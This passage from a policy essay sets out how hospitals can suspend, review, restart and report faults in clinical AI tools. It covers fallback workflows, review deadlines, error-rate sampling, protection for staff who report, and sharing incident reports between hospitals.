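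Whatever the rule for stopping a system, someone has to be able to carry it out. Wong and colleagues, who counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals during the pandemic, concluded that health systems using AI alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them rapidly. A hospital doesn't really have a right to suspend an alert if it has to ask its software vendor to turn it off and may wait through a weekend for that to happen. The purchase contract should give the hospital the ability to turn off alerts itself.

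### Fallbacks, deadlines and restarts

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan a substitute workflow before a tool goes live. For a warning tool, nurses could calculate an older score by hand and check high-risk patients more often. The plan should specify who does the extra work and how everyone will learn that the tool is off, to avoid a repeat of the missed cancellation in Baltimore County.

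A fallback also requires people who can still do the job. If doctors' unaided skills fade as they did in the Polish colonoscopy study, a hospital may find after several years that its staff can no longer carry out the substitute workflow. Staff could practise on old cases, which would keep up their skills without depriving any current patient of a useful tool.

Time limits stop a suspension, or a refusal to suspend, from becoming permanent because no one reviews it. In one workable arrangement, a nurse's emergency suspension would last four hours, by which time an on-call reviewer must end it or extend it to three days. The committee would then have two weeks to decide and give reasons.

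The rules also have to cover reviews that miss their deadline. If the tool automatically comes back on, managers can defeat a valid complaint by doing nothing, but if it stays off, opponents can remove a useful tool by prolonging the review. The default should therefore depend on which option would do more harm, so that a suspect dose calculator stays off and a proven warning tool comes back on. In both cases, the matter should then go to someone more senior.

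Before a restart, the committee should identify the cause, fix it and test the tool on the cases that prompted the suspension. It should also test new cases, because a repair can fix the known errors and create others. If reviewers check 150 random outputs and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. (At a rate of 2%, the chance of 150 clean outputs is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.) This check can miss high error rates in small groups. If only five of the 150 outputs concern dialysis patients, the tool could make serious errors for a third of such patients and still have about a 13% chance of making none in those five.

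Sometimes a tool can restart unchanged because conditions have returned to normal. Michigan resumed its old sepsis alerts after the pause. In such cases, the committee should record which conditions caused the trouble, so that staff know when to expect it again. After any restart, the committee also needs a new baseline for overrides, since staff may distrust a repaired tool for months.

### Protecting the people who report

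Lawmakers can more easily protect staff from retaliation for an override than for a report, because an override leaves a record in the patient's chart. A report may be only a conversation with a supervisor, who can later deny it. A simple safeguard is to number and date every report and have the reporter keep a copy, as nurses do with their objection forms.

Reporters may also fear revealing their own mistakes. In its reply to the inspector general, the VA's health service said its forthcoming guidance would include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. Some penalties are reasonable, but a doctor who pasted an AI summary into a chart without checking it, and later found an invented diagnosis in it, would have to choose between warning others and staying out of trouble. Aviation's waiver deals with this problem. A hospital could similarly promise not to discipline staff for honest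 mistakes they report promptly, while keeping the power to act on deliberate or repeated misuse.

Confidentiality is harder to provide on a ward than in an airline. If only one nurse was on duty when an alert failed, removing her name won't hide her identity from her manager. Her report could go first to someone outside her line of management, who would investigate several similar reports together before showing anything to the ward. If she reported anonymously, reviewers couldn't ask her what she saw unless she had a way to reply. A case number would let her check for a response and answer questions without giving her name.

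### Telling other institutions

Hospitals that use the same tool today are in a similar position to the airlines of 1974, because one can find a fault without the others hearing of it. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest sharing reports through *Patient Safety Organizations*, federally listed bodies that collect confidential reports from health care providers. Joyce and colleagues also mention vendors' user groups and a registry run by the American College of Radiology. The registry automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals, and the pooled data can reveal trends that a single hospital has too few cases to detect.

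A shared report needs enough detail for another hospital to use it. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports include the product and version, the clinical setting, the input and output, what the user did next, how serious the event was and whether it has happened again. It also proposes including an *exposure denominator*, the number of times the tool was used. Ten errors in 1,000 uses suggest a much worse problem than ten in 100,000, but the two look the same in an ordinary incident report.

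Hospitals may hesitate to write safety reports if a patient's lawyer could use them in court. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider *safe harbours*, which limit an organisation's liability if it meets certain conditions. A narrow safe harbour would protect the shared safety report without affecting the patient's records or the right to sue. If the protection were broad, a hospital could escape responsibility for a harm simply by reporting it.

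A hospital that suspends a tool could send the vendor and other users a short notice within a day, giving the version and the suspected fault, and send its findings later. The first notice will sometimes be wrong, so other hospitals should check their own outputs but not have to switch the tool off. The vendor should then have to tell every customer, including those that never complained, whether it has confirmed the fault.
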